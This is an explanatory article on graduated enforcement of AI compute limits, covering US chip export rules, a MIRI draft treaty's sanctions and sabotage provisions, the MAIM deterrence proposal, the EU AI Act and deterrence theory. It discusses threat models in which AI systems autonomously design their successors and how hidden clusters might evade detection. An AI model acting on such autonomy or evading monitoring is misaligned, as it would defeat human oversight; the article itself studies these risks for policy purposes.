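# Graduated Enforcement of AI Compute Controls, from Export Controls and Sanctions to Covert Sabotage

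## AI compute controls and what counts as breaking them

AI compute controls are rules that limit who may hold the specialized chips used for advanced artificial intelligence, or how much computing power ("compute") may go into building a single AI system. Some governments already restrict the sale of AI chips abroad, and researchers have drafted international agreements that would cap the training of AI systems worldwide. Under graduated enforcement, the states that uphold these rules respond to violations with increasingly severe measures: cutting off the supply of chips, sanctions, switching off or seizing hardware, covert sabotage and, finally, open attack.

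Four terms from the study of strategy recur in this subject. An enforcement ladder is a set of responses to a violation, ordered from mild to severe. A credible threat is one that the target believes because the threatener would find it worth carrying out if defied. Deterrence is the use of such threats to keep someone from acting, either by attaching worse consequences to the act or by making it look likely to fail. Escalation is the growth of a dispute in severity or scope, whether or not either side intends it.

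### Why states control compute

Training is the process in which a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. It takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms, like the finished model itself, are files that anyone can copy easily, so a government will struggle to keep them from a rival. Compute is easier to control because it depends on chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for controlling compute on four properties. Large training sites are detectable, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that an owner or seller can physically keep them from others. Computing power is quantifiable, so regulators can set numerical thresholds. Finally, very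 few firms make the chips.

That last property lets a handful of governments cut off the supply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists the points where the supply chain depends on a few companies. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates about 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three firms dominate production of the specialized memory. The paper includes the caveat that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

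Controlling compute is an imperfect way to control AI. A compute rule catches large general-purpose projects but can miss small specialized ones. Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow but dangerous models need few chips, and that better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the number any project needs. They also warn that every control creates an incentive to smuggle chips, evade the rules or build a separate chip industry.

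The rules measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that go into it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. How fast a site can perform these operations is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision. A cluster is a set of chips that work together as one system, normally in a single data center.

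### National controls and a proposed international limit

The controls in force today are national, and the main ones are American. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China and licenses the sale of some lesser ones. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip China can buy with a license. These rules govern who gets the chips but don't limit the size of a training run, and China never agreed to them. A violation is an offense against American law, usually by a company.

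What counts as a violation also changes. Until November 2026, the American rules dealt mainly with where chips went, and Chinese companies could rent time on American chips in third countries. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, so unlicensed arrangements that had been legal became violations (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026).

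An international limit exists only as a proposal. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a full treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to be reported in advance, approved by American and Chinese inspectors on site, and monitored. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. A cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents could operate only in a declared and monitored facility.

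A stricter cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The weights of many such models, the numbers that make them work, are already public. No treaty could recall them, but it could stop people from improving them much. The draft also presumes that unauthorized development beyond the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. In a dispute, an enforcing state would have to prove the conduct but not the motive.

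The time a run takes is its total FLOP divided by the number of chips and by each chip's actual speed. Scher and colleagues assume H100s that calculate with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their top speed, and that run at half that speed in practice. Each chip then performs about 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster could enter the supervised band but would find the banned one impractical. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters. Its third column uses 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model to pass that level, and about 30 models had passed it by 2025, according to the estimate in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

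| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the site, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 17 weeks | 3 years | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 17 weeks | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | Easy |

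The lower rows somewhat understate the time needed, since big clusters lose speed to communication between chips. Even so, a site with 1,000 chips, which the authorities might not find, could cross the banned line in under two weeks, and most sanctions take far longer than that to hurt.

Breakout time is the interval between the start of a violation and the point at which it produces what the regime was meant to prevent, in this case a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban's threshold low, slightly below the 3×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in 2025, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Crossing that threshold would not in itself produce a superintelligence, so the true breakout time is longer than the table's figures by an unknown amount. If states dismantled existing chips and the factories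 that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues instead keep the chips running under supervision so that they remain available for ordinary uses, and accept the shorter warning.

### Kinds of violation

The most familiar breach is chip diversion, in which a buyer obtains chips under one declaration and passes them to a person or place that the rule excludes. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that sells computing power to Chinese firms, was suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. After a diversion, someone still has to install the chips, connect them and train a model, which usually leaves time for slow measures such as prosecution or refusing further licenses.

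Under the draft, an undeclared cluster is any set of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university lab. A computer science department that missed the draft's 120-day deadline for declaring its machines would formally commit the same breach as a government that hid a data center with tens of thousands of chips.

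An oversized training run may use chips that are legal and declared. Cutting the power stops a run in progress, but once the run has finished, the model is a file that can easily be copied, and seizing the chips no longer takes it away. The draft allows for honest mistakes. A state that discovers an oversized run on its territory must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the coalition's approval.

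The draft also restricts research, including work on more efficient training methods, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and a cap on compute alone would lose most of its effect. But a new algorithm may come from a few researchers with ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues concede, and a chip embargo would not stop them. Enforcement would have to focus on people instead, through interviews, penalties, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps well-paid work elsewhere.

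Open withdrawal differs from these other cases because a state that leaves a treaty by its rules does not break them. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must cooperate while the others make sure it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. This guards against a member that leaves in order to race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long, and members would want to be free in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started to build one. Under either notice period, states could still dispute whether a withdrawal was legitimate. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's announced withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

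### Kinds of violator

A government that wants firms under its jurisdiction to follow compute controls can enforce them through its police and courts, so no other state needs to make threats. If the government ignores a firm's violations, or is itself the firm's customer, the matter becomes a dispute between states.

A small country that imports all its chips is exposed to a supply cut, and probably to financial pressure as well. China is much less exposed. Bessent said in November that Chinese orders for the H200 had been scarce as the country builds its own chip industry, though he thought that industry "many years behind". If China has largely stopped buying these chips, refusing to sell them puts little pressure on it. The draft also protects the United States and China by making them its initial Executive Council, which acts by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own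 sites. Finke expects great powers in such an agreement to feel only minor material constraints and to comply mainly for the sake of their reputation, unless the members first acquire technical means to halt one another's chips.

What counts as a violation also depends on whether a state has joined the treaty. Members have accepted the limits and remedies in advance, but a state outside the treaty breaks no treaty obligation by training a very large model, even if members find it alarming. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same gap. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. For non-members, the draft relies first on denying them hardware, with a presumption against selling them AI chips or the machines that make them.

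These differences are the main reason for graduated enforcement. A chip embargo might well work against an importing state that still needs half the chips for its undeclared cluster. It would be nearly useless against a great power already partway through a training run that exceeds the limit. An air strike would be a grossly disproportionate response to a university that had failed to file a form.

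### The political situation in December 2026

No binding international agreement limits AI compute, so the only compute rules anyone can break today are national. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposal did not exist. Since then, some people in the industry have asked for milder measures. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Amodei opposes a general pause. The legislation he outlined in November would require risk assessments, outside testing and waiting periods at leading laboratories, but it would not cap training worldwide.

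The two governments that any such cap would need, the United States and China, are talking. At a summit in Washington in September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs. Bessent announced the launch of the dialogue in November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19. By Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both sides wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what that meant.

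MIRI's sketch of a path toward a treaty includes an incident channel, in the form of secure lines between senior officials. At the same early stage, the two countries would notify each other of major training runs and disclose their most powerful hardware. They would negotiate verifiable limits only after that. The mood in Shenzhen did not clearly favor these steps. Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi asked for joint work on its safety. The two are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

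## The enforcement ladders that have been proposed

No government has adopted a ladder of responses to states that break a compute limit, but several authors have proposed one. The most detailed, in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, has two parts. Article XI lists what the treaty's Executive Council can do after it finds a violation. Article XII lets any member state act without the Council's approval, by force if necessary, to stop an attempt to build superintelligence. Both parts can therefore operate at the same time.

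### The Council's options in the MIRI draft

Under Article XI of the draft, a member that suspects another of cheating first asks it for an explanation. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the Council can investigate and arrange an inspection. If the Council finds a violation, paragraph 3 gives it four main options: require additional monitoring or restrictions on AI activities, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, the draft's name for sabotage, seizure and military measures under Article XII.

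These options run from mild to severe, but the Council may start with any of them. It has less authority over the harsher measures. It can "require" monitoring and the surrender of chips, but only "call for" sanctions and "recommend" Protective Actions, because the member states control their banks, borders and armed forces. Scher and colleagues took this arrangement from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose governing bodies can recommend collective measures against a violator and bring grave cases to the United Nations.

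Because the Council acts by consensus, a finding against the United States or China, its two initial members, would need that country's own agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same enforcement articles, but its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members from around the world. This council decides most matters by majority, so eight members could find the United States in violation over its objection.

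Washington and Beijing would probably find the larger council harder to accept. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller one as reflecting "the underlying geopolitical realities", but with a smaller council, other members could use only Article XII against the two countries where most advanced AI development takes place.

### Protective Actions

Article XII applies when there is credible evidence that a member state, a non-member or a private group is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or imminently intends to. Given the draft's presumption about motive, evidence of an illegal training run would be enough. Any action has to be necessary and proportionate, so late paperwork should not justify an attack. The draft cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter as the legal basis, though many lawyers would doubt that this right covers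 an attack on a training run.

States are supposed to try other approaches before using force, and the draft names four: trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the Security Council. It doesn't set an order or a minimum time for them to work, and it doesn't require a state to try all four.

It also waives them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which it leaves undefined. This exception could let states skip much of the ladder. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could cross the prohibited threshold before sanctions began to hurt. A state that wanted to go straight to force could easily call such a case time-sensitive, and it would often be right. The peaceful steps matter more for slow violations, such as stockpiling chips or building a secret data center. Scher and colleagues hope that the Council will settle disputes fast enough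 for states to wait for its rulings, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

The Protective Actions include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, the interdiction or seizure of chip clusters, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. The article doesn't rank these measures. A few months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) described the whole range of enforcement more simply in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and gave a precedent for each part. The range began with closer monitoring and inspections, which Iran accepted in its 2015 nuclear deal. Next came sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes, which the Security Council imposed on North Korea. The last resort was destroying AI infrastructure, for which he cited Stuxnet, the cyberattack that damaged Iranian centrifuges,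 and the June 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. These cases show that states will sometimes go this far to stop a technology they fear. They are weaker evidence of whether such measures work, and Scher said he did not yet know how effective the 2025 strikes had been.

A state that takes a Protective Action has to publish a statement when the action begins or "as soon as security permits". The statement explains the purpose, identifies the activities and assets under attack, sets out the conditions for stopping, and commits the state to stop once the target meets them. Because the quoted wording sets no deadline, a government could keep sabotage secret for years and argue that security did not yet permit a statement.

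The action must end as soon as the coalition certifies that the dangerous activities have stopped, the target surrenders or destroys its chip clusters under verification, or the acting state itself decides that the threat has eased. The draft also forbids using Protective Actions to take territory, change a regime, extract resources or pursue wider military aims. These limits are partly meant to reassure the target, because a government under attack is more likely to give up its chips if it has reason to believe that the attacks will then stop and that it will stay in power.

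To keep a strike on one data center from starting a war, members promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. The promise would do more to restrain the target's allies, if they have joined the treaty, than the target itself. A target that isn't a member has promised nothing, and a member could say that the attack was disproportionate, so the promise didn't apply.

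The Council reviews every Protective Action afterward. If it finds that one was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can use its Article XI options against the state that carried it out. This review is the draft's main safeguard against misuse, but it is weakest against the United States and China, whose misuse would be the most dangerous. Either could attack a third country and then block a finding against itself. Under the 15-seat version, neither could block a finding alone.

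### States that leave the treaty

Article XV is meant to keep a violator from escaping enforcement by withdrawing. During its notice period, the departing state must place its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under Council-approved control or make them permanently inoperable. Article XII still applies after it leaves. The state loses its right to run large clusters under supervision, and the remaining members can still use force if they find credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

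Scher and colleagues cite as their precedent North Korea, which the Security Council sanctioned after its first nuclear test in 2006 even though it had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison only partly supports the draft, because the Security Council's power comes from the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea, whereas a state that had left the AI treaty could say that it no longer consented to Article XII. They also acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons program. They mention stronger safeguards that states could agree on in advance, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but left these out to keep the draft's means of deterrence minimal.

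### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The MIRI draft depends on a treaty between the great powers. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a ladder for a world without such a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Since each side could do this to the other, both would hesitate to make a bid for dominance.

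The MAIM ladder begins with espionage, which a state uses to learn how far its rival has got. The next step is covert sabotage to slow the rival's project. If that achieves too little, the state can turn to overt cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centers, though the three authors thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. The top step is wider hostilities, which could include threats against targets unrelated to AI.

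MAIM's ladder has no economic steps. *Superintelligence Strategy* does discuss export controls, but mainly as a way to keep advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states. After espionage, MAIM goes straight to the kind of measure that the MIRI draft reserves for the last resort. One reason may be that the intended target is a superpower with its own chips, which could probably endure sanctions for longer than it needed to finish a training run.

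Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that minimal forms of MAIM don't need a treaty either, while more stable forms would add verification and enforcement. In the minimal version, each state decides for itself when to act. The clearest trigger they offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research autonomously and design their own successors. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because it depends on what the chips are doing, and from outside it may look like any other heavy use of a data center.

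David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argued that a recursion could also finish within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months or years. If those projections are wrong, they say, better monitoring would at least let states agree on earlier lines that leave more margin.

Unlike Article XII, MAIM has no public statement, no conditions for stopping and no review. Its aim is to disable a project, so an attack would presumably end when the project did, or when the rival opened it to inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the lower steps to inform both sides. The rival learns from mild sabotage that others are alarmed and prepared to do more. If the rival refuses to negotiate and hardens its data centers against attack, the others learn that it means to go ahead regardless.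 Under MAIM, states should therefore avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated the risk of war as high if states rely on threats of sabotage and low if they agree to halt dangerous AI development, though they granted that sabotage threats need much less cooperation. The ratings are their own judgments, and both work for MIRI, which campaigns for a halt. Their reasoning is still plausible. Threats of sabotage keep the peace only while each side can detect and sabotage the other's projects, and new technology could end either condition.

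Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. They may well be right that states would have reason to attack each other's projects even without a theory of deterrence. But that doesn't explain why a ladder should leave out sanctions and embargoes, which would give a suspected state more chances to back down before anyone damaged its data centers.

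### Shorter and more centralized proposals

The idea of destroying a data center to enforce a compute limit predates both ladders. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a shutdown of all large training runs, a ceiling on training compute that would fall over time, and tracking of every AI chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The article proposes no steps between tracking chips and bombing the data center that holds them. It would also allow a strike unusually early, while the cluster was still being built and before anyone had trained a model on it.

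Some readers described *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* as a call for a treaty "with teeth". A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the article objected that the phrase obscured Yudkowsky's proposal to attack countries whether or not they had signed anything. Article XII of the MIRI draft also applies to non-members, but the draft adds the peaceful steps, limits and review that Yudkowsky's article lacked.

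*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), from the same year, is at the other extreme and contains neither sanctions nor force. It would ban AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, the figure that MIRI later chose. Each state would prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a dangerous training run on its territory or cutting off public access to a dangerous model. Each would also report suspected projects to the Security Council and settle disputes with other members peacefully. Members would later negotiate over an international agency to enforce the rules. This arrangement could work well against a reckless company whose government wanted to stop it. If the government were the violator, other members would have little beyond diplomacy and the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

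Under a more recent proposal, member states would place most of the world's advanced computing power under one international organization, which would run the leading AI systems and give members access to them. A state would lose access to the best models for a minor violation, to all advanced models for a more serious one, and to part of its general computing power in the gravest cases. Each harsher penalty would require a larger majority. Separately, about 30 percent of the members could vote to switch off a dangerous cluster remotely. As a last resort, individual states could strike the facilities, which the organization would locate far from cities for that reason.

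This design has the widest range of mild penalties, and no single great power could block a shutdown. But the penalties work only on states that have already given up control of their chips. Persuading the United States and China to do that would be at least as hard as persuading them to accept MIRI's inspectors.

### The EU AI Act

One graduated system is already law, though it binds companies, not states. The European Union's AI Act covers firms that offer general-purpose AI models on the EU market. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, so the firm offering it has extra duties, such as testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. Firms may legally train such a model, but they violate the Act if they fail to meet these duties.

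Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties itself. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If those don't suffice, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access that can include source code. Under Article 93 it can then tell the company to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before it orders such measures, it can open a dialogue with the company and accept binding commitments in their place.

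The Commission can enforce each of these steps with fines. Article 101 lets it fine a company that breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores an order. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The Act works in this orderly way because the Commission has jurisdiction over a market that companies want to sell in. A company can escape most of the pressure by staying out of Europe, and the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Act would be of little use against a government's secret project. Unlike the Commission, a treaty's Council dealing with a great power would lack investigators with a right of access, penalties it could impose itself, and a court whose rulings both sides had to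 obey.

### The ladders compared

| Ladder | Steps, mildest first | Trigger | Who decides | What ends the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Article XI | More monitoring or restrictions; surrender of chips; call for sanctions; recommendation of Protective Actions | Finding that a member broke the treaty | Executive Council, by consensus | Not specified |
| MIRI draft, Article XII | Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or Security Council appeal; then sabotage, seizure or military action | Credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, inside or outside the treaty | Any member state, with Council review afterward | Certified halt, verified loss of the chips, or the acting state's own judgment |
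| MAIM | Espionage; covert sabotage; overt cyberattack; physical attack; wider hostilities | A rival's bid for dominance, above all through automated AI research | Each state for itself | Not specified |
| TIME article, 2023 | Chip tracking; air strike | A large cluster in a country outside the agreement | States in the agreement | Not specified |
| Compute-cap treaty, 2023 | Emergency halt at home; negotiation; report to the Security Council | Development above 10^24 FLOP, or suspicion of highly dangerous AI | Each state at home; the Security Council abroad | Not specified |
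| Multi-state compute organization | Loss of the best models; loss of all advanced models; less computing power; remote shutdown; military strike | Breach of the organization's rules | The organization; about 30 percent of members for a shutdown; single states for a strike | Compliance, by implication |
| EU AI Act | Information request; evaluation; corrective measures; restriction or recall, with fines possible throughout | Suspected breach by a company, or systemic risk | European Commission, subject to EU courts | Compliance or binding commitments |

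The ladders that end in force all leave the use of force to individual states or a group of states, even where an international body judges the milder measures. This avoids a veto, but a state could then attack over an alleged violation that the responsible body had examined and rejected. Only Article XII specifies when an attack must stop.

They also share the technical assumption that outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress early enough to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies this assumption in Yudkowsky's article. If dangerous systems came to need only a few chips, or if the decisive advance took only a few days, a state might never get the chance to use its ladder.

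### Whether to state the top steps openly

Arms control treaties don't usually mention air strikes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no list of penalties, and Israel and the United States were not following any procedure in it when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues accept that an AI treaty could also omit any mention of force and rely on states to understand that it was possible, but they give two reasons for stating the possibility in the treaty.

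Scher and colleagues give two reasons for a treaty to say openly that members might attack. The first is deterrence. Some governments may believe that superintelligence would benefit them, and warnings about the danger won't stop them. Scher and colleagues think such a government is more likely to hold back if it knows what the others are prepared to do. The second is control over the use of force. A treaty can hardly require a public statement, forbid conquest or set conditions for stopping if it never mentions that members might attack.

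*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay in favor of such a treaty, also argues that it would be dishonest to ask for an international ban while pretending that no force stood behind it. The force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", like the force behind an ordinary criminal law. If every government knows where the line is and what the penalty is for crossing it, none should ever have to face that penalty.

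Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to signal when they would resort to severe sabotage, to avoid conflicts caused by misjudging a rival. But they see advantages in leaving the exact line vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Their comparison to law may be better, since people manage to follow laws that require "reasonable" conduct without defining it precisely. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat to attack anyone who builds "AGI" would be too vague to have much effect, because nobody agrees on what the term means.

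Other arguments also favor saying less about enforcement. If a government publicly promises to bomb any site above a certain size and someone builds one, it must bomb the site or lose credibility, even if a milder response would have been enough. Explicit clauses could also keep countries from joining. The MIRI treaty would require a state to accept in writing that other members may attack its territory, and its parliament might reject that even if it supported the limits on AI. An aggressor could also cite a published right to attack as a pretext for war.

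The MIRI draft largely avoids the problem of promising an automatic response. It says that members "may" take Protective Actions but doesn't require them to, and it doesn't tie particular violations to particular attacks. A government would know that a training run above 10^24 FLOP was forbidden, but it couldn't be sure how the others would respond to one. MAIM instead publishes the order of the responses and leaves the limit to later talks between rivals. The MIRI draft's arrangement looks less likely to lead to an accidental war, because a state can stay below a limit only if it knows what the limit is.

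## How a lower step is meant to make a higher one believable

Governments may not believe a threat to destroy a data center. If the country that owns it has nuclear weapons, an attack could bring the attacker more harm than the illegal training run would, and both sides can see this. Advocates of graduated enforcement hope that taking milder steps first will make the threat easier to believe. Their reasoning draws on nuclear strategy, the study of crisis bargaining and the regulation of business. The debate over MAIM is the hardest test of that reasoning so far.

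### The violator's calculation and the enforcer's

A threat has to pass two calculations. The violator makes one of them, and will comply if

p × C > G

Here G is the net gain it expects from the violation if nobody interferes, C is what punishment would cost it, and p is its own estimate of the chance that punishment will come. The enforcer makes the other calculation, and will act if

q × H > K

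where q is the chance that the action succeeds, H is the harm that success would avert, and K is the cost of acting, including any retaliation.

The violator's p depends partly on what it thinks of the enforcer's calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a violator puts the chance of detection at 80 percent, the chance that the enforcer would then act at 50 percent, and the chance that the action would work at 60 percent. Its p is then 0.24, the product of the three, so to deter it the punishment has to hurt it more than four times as much as the violation would benefit it. If the violator can see that an attack would hurt the enforcer more than it helped, its estimate of the chance that the enforcer would act falls toward zero. A more frightening punishment then makes little difference, and may even weaken the threat, since the most frightening punishments usually also do the most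 harm to the enforcer.

### The theory of graduated threats

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave the best-known account of how to threaten something that no sane leader would deliberately do, in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960) called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". He later illustrated the idea with a story about two mountaineers, which History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells. The two are roped together, arguing beside a crevasse. Neither can plausibly threaten to jump, because that would kill both. But either can step closer to the edge, where the ground might give way, and the one who can bear more of this danger will probably win the argument.

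Graduated steps divide one enormous threat into smaller risks. In an example from History News Network, a threat to drag both people off a cliff isn't credible, but a threat to take a 60 percent chance of falling might be. Similarly, a state that would never choose a war over a training run might still stop a ship carrying chips, knowing that the crews could start shooting. The lower step makes the higher one more believable because there is some chance that it will lead to it. A step with no risk of escalation would not put this kind of pressure on the target. The MIRI draft asks members not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions, which would make those actions safer but would also remove much of the danger that Schelling's theory relies on.

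Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, focused more on deliberate choices. His 1965 book *On Escalation* describes a ladder of 44 rungs that begins with an "ostensible crisis" and ends with "spasm or insensate war". Six thresholds divide the rungs into groups. When a state crosses one, for instance by using a nuclear weapon for the first time, both sides recognize that the conflict has changed. Kahn wanted leaders to see how many options lay between surrender and all-out war.

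The thresholds matter for AI enforcement because a government's willingness to act below one proves little about its willingness to cross it. Imposing every available sanction shows that a government will give up trade, but not that it will risk an attack on its own cities. Years of sanctions on North Korea did not lead to an attack on its nuclear sites, while Iran faced sanctions and then sabotage and air strikes. A target can therefore find precedent for expecting either sanctions alone or an eventual attack.

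Most steps on an enforcement ladder also require what Schelling called compellence. This means making someone stop or undo an action they have already begun, which is harder than deterring it. A deterrent threat can stay in place for decades without anyone having to act on it, while a compellent threat needs a deadline and requires the target to back down in public. A limit on training runs deters until someone breaks it. After that, every further step tries to compel a government that has already committed money and prestige to the project.

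The target also needs a reason to take a mild step seriously. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways leaders can make their threats credible. They can tie their own hands, usually by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for abandoning. Or they can sink costs by doing something that is expensive whatever happens next, such as mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because sending it isn't worthwhile for those who don't mean to follow through. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that real crises don't always follow this logic.

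Many enforcement steps combine the two. A state that imposes sanctions loses some trade, and a president who has promised to keep them until a project stops will find it embarrassing to lift them early. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, by Quek, adds two other kinds of signal: installment costs, which the state incurs over time, and reducible costs, which it incurs at the start but which shrink if it follows through. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could make a threat more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. That would favor preparations useful mainly to a state that intends to act, such as stockpiling whatever the target might withhold in retaliation. This evidence is only suggestive, because the people in the experiments were not governments deciding on war.

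Business regulation offers a gentler model, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite drew as a pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator handles most cases at the wide base, through persuasion. Firms that don't respond face a warning letter, then civil and criminal penalties, and finally the suspension or loss of their license. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator whose only weapon is to close a business will almost never use it, and that the business knows this. A regulator with many sanctions can match the next one to the firm's behavior. Firms respond to persuasion because they know that harsher penalties can follow.

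The pyramid describes the European Commission's powers over AI companies well, but it describes relations between great powers much less well. A regulator can revoke a license with little harm to itself, while a state confronting a nuclear power risks far more harm to itself at the top step than at any lower one. The pyramid does point to a weakness in Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal, because a government that could only track chips or bomb data centers would probably tolerate many violations before bombing one.

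### What earlier steps can change

A lower step can show resolve, but only if it hurts the state that takes it. A chip embargo costs American companies sales. But if Chinese companies have mostly stopped ordering the permitted chips, as Bessent suggested, refusing to sell them shows almost nothing about what Washington would risk. A visa ban on a few executives shows even less. A government that takes these weak steps and then hesitates may convince the target that it will never go further. It would then have done better to start with a higher step or stay silent.

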